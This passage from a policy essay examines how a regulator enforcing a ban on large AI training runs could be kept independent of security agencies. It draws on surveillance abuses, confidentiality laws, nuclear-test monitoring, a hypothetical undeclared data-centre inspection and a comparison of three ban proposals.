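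Commissioners can still approve a bad warrant if an agency misleads them. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioners that it had been storing intercepted data without proper limits on who could copy it or when it had to be deleted. Senior staff had known of serious problems for years, while commissioners approved warrants assuming that MI5 was following the rules. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully between 2014 and 2019. Double approval did more to prevent unjustified warrants than to protect the data collected under them, so an AI enforcer would need checks both when a warrant is approved and after the data is collected.

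### Who found the abuses, and how long correction took

The table gives the approximate time between the start of each practice and its correction.

| Practice | Began | Who brought it to light | Corrected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA copying of telegrams | 1945 | Senate investigators and the press, 1975 | 1975 | 30 years |
| FBI campaign to disrupt domestic political groups | 1956 | Activists who stole FBI files, 1971 | 1971 | 15 years |
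| Bulk collection of American phone records | 2001 | Snowden and journalists, 2013 | 2015 | 14 years |
| MI5's unlawful storage of data | 2014 or earlier | MI5 itself, 2019 | 2019 | At least 5 years |
| FBI failure to get court orders for some Section 702 searches | 2018 | Justice Department audits and the surveillance court | Congress replaced the rule in 2024 | 6 years |
| Unrecorded searches of Section 702 data | 2024 or earlier | Justice Department, the surveillance court and the press | No public sign of correction by October 2026 | At least 2 years |

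Official overseers found several of these problems, and the more recent ones were discovered sooner than those from the Cold War. But the biggest programmes ended only after the public learned of them, usually through stolen or leaked documents. The surveillance court knew about the collection of phone records for seven years before Snowden leaked documents, and kept renewing its approval. The table omits undiscovered abuses, so the true average delay could be longer.

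Six years would be far too long under an AI ban, because if officials misused their access to a leading company's code, a rival or a military laboratory could have built its own version within months.

### Whether safety regulators have the same problem

All the practices in the table involved police or security agencies, whose job is to investigate people, so they are not direct evidence that an AI safety regulator would do the same. A regulator's staff would have less reason to search for protesters or political donors, but police and security agencies could still ask for its data.

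Singapore provides an example from public health. In 2020 its government launched TraceTogether, an app and wearable token that recorded which people had been close to each other, and ministers promised to use the data only to trace Covid-19 infections. In January 2021, when almost 80 per cent of residents had joined, the government told Parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. A general law on criminal evidence overrode the promise, so police could obtain the data without the health authorities changing the system. Parliament passed a new law within a month, but it still let police use the data to investigate serious crimes such as murder and terrorism.

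Police in New Zealand also obtained evidence from a safety agency. After an airliner crashed near Palmerston North in 1995, killing four people, the police went to court to get the cockpit voice recording from the accident investigators. Prosecutors charged the captain with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2001. Pilots objected that crews would speak less freely if police could use the recordings, and Parliament restricted their use in later cases.

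Police sometimes want to use a safety regulator's reputation more than its data. In 2005, American immigration agents posed as representatives of the workplace safety agency and invited workers at an air force base in North Carolina to a compulsory safety briefing. They arrested 48 of them. The agency had not agreed to this, and immigrant workers had good reason to avoid real safety inspectors afterwards. An AI enforcer would likewise have trouble recruiting whistleblowers if FBI agents pretended to work for it.

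Strict confidentiality laws help, but governments can change or break them. Congress suspended the secrecy of American census records during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Congress restricted access to tax records in 1976, after the scandals that Church's committee investigated, but in August 2025 the Internal Revenue Service gave immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers. A federal judge found this unlawful in November, but by then the authorities had the addresses.

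The Aviation Safety Reporting System, an American database, has apparently avoided this. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have used it to report mistakes and near misses in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs it. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database. The FAA has promised not to use the reports to punish anyone, except for reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on separately. The system has received around two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed who made one.

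The protection works because NASA does not keep the names, so it has nothing to hand over if police ask later. An AI regulator could treat reports of accidents and near misses the same way, but not evidence that a company had trained a forbidden model, because it would have to know which company to stop.

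## Ways to separate the regulator from the security agencies

Intelligence agencies and police can influence a regulator through its funding, leaders, staff and the information it receives, so no single rule will make it independent of them. Lawmakers have tried various safeguards in other fields, and an AI regulator could adopt most of them.

### Money, leaders and staff

A separate statute gives the regulator its own purpose. If the regulator were part of the Pentagon or the Commerce Department, its head would answer to someone with other aims, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff answered to people promoting nuclear power. The main drawback is delay, because a new body has to hire experts and write rules that an existing department might already have.

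A separate budget prevents a rival department from cutting off the regulator's money, but the regulator's own head can still decline to take it. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve, without an annual vote, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take nothing for the next quarter. Congress could make an AI regulator's payments automatic, though it would then have less power over a wasteful regulator.

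Fixed terms do little to protect American commissioners now that the president can probably dismiss them at will. Reserving seats for both parties still helps while the members remain in office, because a member from the other party can see the files and publish a dissent. Reserving seats can also cause deadlock. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes to act, and no party may hold more than three of its six seats. It also had too few members to act for most of the period between September 2019 and December 2020.

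A treaty can better protect the head of an international agency from dismissal. EU law lets governments remove a national central bank governor only on narrow grounds, such as serious misconduct, and the governor can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau barred the country's governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties on suspicion of bribery. The court annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence. In 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of taking bribes. A similar rule might have saved José Bustani's job at the OPCW, but such rules can also keep a corrupt official in office.

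A single long term for the regulator's head also helps, because they do not have to please anyone to be reappointed. Both MIRI drafts instead allow reappointment, and the council that decides on it can also dismiss the Director-General.

A ban on lent staff prevents governments from paying inspectors' salaries, as they did at UNSCOM. The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, goes further by permanently barring anyone who has worked for the CIA. It also generally bars people for ten years after they have done other intelligence work. These rules are meant to keep host countries from suspecting volunteers of spying. Even so, in 2007 a security officer at the American embassy in Bolivia asked volunteers to report on Cubans and Venezuelans they met. The State Department admitted that this violated its policy.

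An AI regulator with a similar rule would lose people who know how to find hidden sites. It could hire former intelligence officers who had left their agencies for good, but use them as analysts and keep them out of inspection teams.

### Controlling information

UNMOVIC's rule was to accept intelligence from spy agencies but not share any in return. This stops the agencies from using inspectors to gather intelligence, but they may then offer fewer tips. A regulator could reduce that risk by publishing its inspection results, which would give the agencies the same information as everyone else.

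A legal bar on using inspection data for other purposes has to override other laws. Singapore's promise to limit the use of its contact-tracing data did not. Germany has a stronger rule for its motorway toll on lorries, which relies on cameras and devices in the vehicles. The law forbids anyone to pass on, use or seize the toll data under any other law. Police have had to investigate serious crimes without the data. From 2008 a lorry driver fired more than 700 shots at other vehicles, and federal police had to set up their own number-plate readers to find him. They arrested him in 2013.

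Inspection warrants let a judge stop a regulator from choosing its targets for bad reasons. The American rule on workplace inspections comes from a 1975 dispute at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. When a safety inspector arrived, the owner, Bill Barlow, asked and learned that nobody had complained, so he refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that he had the right to refuse.

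The government can get such a warrant by showing specific evidence of a violation or by showing that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as visiting every site above a certain size once a year. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced.

The warrant requirement has exceptions for closely regulated trades, such as selling guns or alcohol, and in 1987 the Supreme Court added junkyards. A government might argue that AI development qualifies too. Congress could settle this by requiring warrants in the ban itself, although judges may approve most applications without much scrutiny.

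Warrant requirements can also weaken an international inspectorate. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it insisted that officials get a warrant if the owner of an American site refused entry. For a challenge inspection, this had to be a criminal warrant based on probable cause, and getting one might mean revealing secret intelligence to a judge. The Senate also barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The following year Congress let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If the United States attached similar conditions to an AI treaty, China would probably demand the same ones.

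Technical checks that reveal only whether an owner kept the rule offer the strongest protection, because inspectors cannot pass on information they never see. But the devices needed for these checks are not ready, and they might miss a way of breaking the ban that their designers had not expected.

### Expiry dates, audits and whistleblowers

Lawmakers could make the ban permanent but let the most intrusive powers expire after a few years. To renew them, officials would have to show that they still needed to question researchers or read training data. But the powers could also lapse by accident. In July 2023 a federal programme to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists expired, although the House had voted 409–1 to extend it, because Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 sites, and Congress had not restored it two years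 later.

An outside auditor can find abuses that the regulator would rather hide. The auditor should work for Congress, so that the president cannot fire them. They would need access to companies' secrets, which would give spies another target. To reduce that risk, the auditor could read the most sensitive files at the regulator's office without taking copies.

Whistleblowers need to be able to report to someone outside the organisation they are accusing. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the NSA, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general and to congressional staff about one of the agency's surveillance programmes. He later also spoke to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, which carried up to 35 years in prison. A year later they dropped all ten, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. His experience probably discouraged colleagues from making complaints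 of their own.

An AI law could let the regulator's staff report classified abuses directly to the auditor, and protect employees of AI companies who report violations. Protection can also attract false or malicious complaints, so someone has to check each complaint.

### The nuclear-test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but the organisation preparing for it already runs about 300 monitoring stations around the world. They record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which shares the raw data and its analysis with every member state.

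The staff in Vienna work out where and when each event happened and filter out the ones that look natural. The treaty leaves each government to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Once the treaty is in force, a member will also be able to add evidence from its own satellites and ask for an inspection, which will need 30 votes on a council of 51.

The network detects large explosions well. More than 20 stations recorded North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, even though it was small. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test.

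Shared data is also useful when one government accuses another. In February 2026 an American official said that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in June 2020. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, replied that the network had not detected anything consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The network can reliably detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so a smaller test could have gone undetected. But other governments could examine the records themselves instead of having to take either side's word.

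The host country operates the stations on its territory, which is a weakness. After an explosion at a Russian missile range released radiation in August 2019, several Russian stations stopped sending data. The other members soon noticed, and the missing data aroused suspicion.

An AI agency could share data on chip sales, customs and electricity use with its members in the same way, and no single intelligence service would control what they saw. It would have to leave out exact locations because they could help an attacker. It would also have less evidence to work with, because a data centre doesn't shake the ground thousands of kilometres away as a nuclear explosion does.

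### An undeclared data centre

Suppose Congress has banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations, required owners to register large groups of AI chips, and created a regulator with all the safeguards described so far. A foreign chip dealer tells the CIA that 2,000 H100s, supposedly sold to a group of hospitals, went to a warehouse near Columbus, Ohio. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, these chips would take almost five months to reach the limit, so the regulator probably has time to check the story.

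A small office with security-cleared staff receives the tip and records the sender, the arrival time and the allegation. The office automatically sends a copy to the auditor in Congress. The CIA gets a receipt but no further information until the regulator publishes its findings.

Analysts in a separate office check the claim against records the CIA does not control. The hospitals have not registered any such chips. The electricity company reports a new three-megawatt connection to the warehouse, enough for about 2,000 homes, although the owner says the building stores furniture.

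The regulator uses this evidence to ask a federal judge for an inspection warrant. It tells the judge that an intelligence tip started the inquiry but does not rely on the tip, so the CIA can protect the dealer. Officials should not hide the tip altogether. In 2013 journalists revealed that the Drug Enforcement Administration had trained agents to conceal from courts that some investigations had begun with intelligence intercepts, which meant defendants could not challenge evidence they did not know existed.

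Inspectors enter the warehouse with federal marshals. They may photograph the chips and copy serial numbers and the logs of how much computation each job used. They may not copy customers' files or the model itself, and they run any tests of the model on site. The logs show a training run that has reached 6 × 10²⁴ operations and would pass the limit in about two months. The inspectors order the owner to suspend it, and the order lapses after three days unless a judge extends it.

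A tribunal separate from the inspectors would rule on cases, as in American workplace safety law, where one agency inspects businesses and proposes fines and a three-member commission hears appeals. That commission lost its quorum in April 2023 and could not decide cases for more than two years, so an AI tribunal would need a way to replace missing members quickly. An owner facing a fine might also be able to demand a jury trial before paying, because the Supreme Court gave people accused of securities fraud that right in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024).

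If the tribunal finds a violation, it can order the owner to give up the chips, and marshals enforce the order. Only the Justice Department can ask for a prison sentence, and it has to convince a jury.

A warehouse abroad would be harder to deal with. Under the ISIA draft published with *If Anyone Builds It*, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving during that time, which should stop the owner from driving the chips away. But the council that authorised the inspection would also rule on the violation. The agreement by Scher and colleagues also gives both jobs to one body.

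### When someone abuses the system

Suppose the Ohio warehouse belongs to a friend of the president, and the head of the regulator tells the analysts to drop the case. The judge can do nothing because nobody applies for a warrant. The separate budget doesn't prevent this, and the president can replace commissioners who object.

But the auditor still has a copy of the tip, and an analyst can safely tell the auditor that the electricity records support it. Congress can then question the head in public. Congress could also make cases harder to suppress by requiring that every application go to the judge after ten days unless a majority of commissioners vote in writing to stop it. If the law let state attorneys general enforce the ban, Ohio's attorney general could take over the case. A determined president could probably still prevent a federal inspection, but would struggle to keep the interference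 secret.

A false tip is easier to deal with. The dealer may have lied, or an intelligence official may want to punish a company that refused to work for the military. If the warehouse uses little electricity and the missing chips turn up in a hospital, the regulator has no evidence to show a judge. Suppose intelligence services send 20 tips a year, and four are right. If the analysts' checks confirm those four but wrongly support two of the other 16, inspectors would enter six sites and leave 14 innocent owners alone.

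Inspectors acting on a tip might find an innocent site with machines mining bitcoin, which also use a lot of power. Limits on what inspectors may copy would protect the owner from much of the harm, because they would leave with little more than photographs and serial numbers. A record of each agency's past tips would show which agencies were often wrong.

The government might instead want the data for policing. Suppose the warehouse also runs a chatbot, and the FBI wants to know which of its users organised a protest. The regulator has no conversations to hand over because its inspectors never copied any. A legal bar like the one in the German toll law also stops the FBI from demanding the inspection records, unless Congress changes it.

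The FBI could try to send its own agents in with the inspectors, but the inspectors' warrant probably would not cover them. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), a case about fire investigators searching a burned house, the Supreme Court said that officials whose main aim is to find evidence of a crime need a criminal warrant. The FBI could still get a criminal warrant and go to the company directly, as it can today.

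The limits on copying therefore protect people in all three situations, although they cannot make a reluctant regulator act. The warrant works against a false tip and an overeager police force, but it does not help when the regulator's head wants to protect someone, which is when the auditor and whistleblowers matter most.

### The difficulty of relying on tips

The hardest problem is that the regulator may need the agencies' intelligence to find hidden sites, and the agencies can then steer it by choosing what to share. Checking every tip does not prevent this, because the tips can all be true and still leave sites out. Suppose there are ten hidden data centres, and five belong to military contractors. If the agency reports only the other five, the regulator will make five correct findings and never learn that it is enforcing the ban selectively.

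The regulator can reduce this danger by finding some sites itself. The number it can find depends largely on how much computing the ban allows. A developer needs about 800 H100s to reach 10²⁵ operations within a year, and these use around 1.2 megawatts with cooling. Electricity records should reveal many sites of that size. Reaching MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ takes only about 80 chips and 120 kilowatts, which is less than many supermarkets use. A regulator enforcing the lower limit would depend much more on informants and spies, so a stricter ban may require a less independent enforcer.

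The regulator would also depend less on any one country's agencies if it took tips from several countries, especially rivals. China would have a strong reason to report an American site that the CIA had kept quiet about, as the CIA would for Chinese sites. A national regulator might hesitate to accept a tip from Beijing, but it could check the tip the same way it would check one from the CIA. Rival services might still both miss a site, or privately agree to ignore each other's sites.

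Whistleblowers and random visits to large buildings with unusual power use would give the regulator further sources of its own. Random visits would also protect informants, since the owner of a hidden site could not tell whether the inspectors had come because of a tip. But the visits would waste some of the inspectors' time and annoy many innocent owners.

### How the AI proposals compare

The table compares three proposals with these designs. Its entries for the congressional bill come mainly from the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, so the full bill may settle some points that the summary leaves open.

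| Design | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | ISIA draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate statute and budget** | New department; summary leaves its funding open | New agency; all members contribute, and their conference adopts the budget | Technical body under a two-country council, which funds it |
| **Protected terms and mixed appointments** | No; the president can dismiss the secretary | Partly; four-year term, but two-thirds of the council can recall the head | Weak; four-year term, but the United States and China can recall the head |
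| **Ban on lent staff** | Summary leaves this open | No; governments send representatives to the research division | No; inspectors representing the two powers approve training runs |
| **One-way intelligence** | Summary leaves this open | Partly; the agency keeps details of declared runs secret unless it finds a violation | No; the two powers receive what the technical body learns |
| **Bar on other uses of data** | Summary leaves this open | Partly; inspectors report only what is relevant to the treaty | Partly; inspectors may not remove data from training sites |
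| **Outside approval for entry** | Summary leaves this open, but the Constitution would normally require a warrant | Council majority; the role of national courts is open | Both council members; the role of national courts is open |
| **Checks that reveal only compliance** | Summary leaves this open | Possible; the agency chooses and develops the methods | Possible; members would develop secure monitoring for chips |
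| **Expiry dates** | The pause ends once the department is ready; the ban is permanent | Emergency changes to the limits lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them | Emergency changes to the limits lapse after 30 days unless both powers approve them |
| **Outside audit and whistleblowing** | Scientific advisory board; summary leaves whistleblower protection open | Strong whistleblower protection; outside audit is open | Strong whistleblower protection; outside audit is open |

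Congress could add most of the missing safeguards to its bill without weakening the ban. The department could find just as many violations if the law barred it from sharing inspection data with the FBI for other investigations. It could also do without staff on loan from the Pentagon if Congress let it pay enough to hire its own.

ISIA's drafters could replace the national representatives in its research division with independent scientists. They could also require an independent tribunal to find misconduct before the council could dismiss the Director-General.

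The MIRI agreement would be much harder to change. Scher and colleagues want inspections to help the two powers verify compliance for themselves, so keeping the results from their governments would defeat much of the purpose. The agreement could still limit what the governments did with the information, but the technical body would have little chance of finding out if the CIA or China's Ministry of State Security secretly broke that limit.
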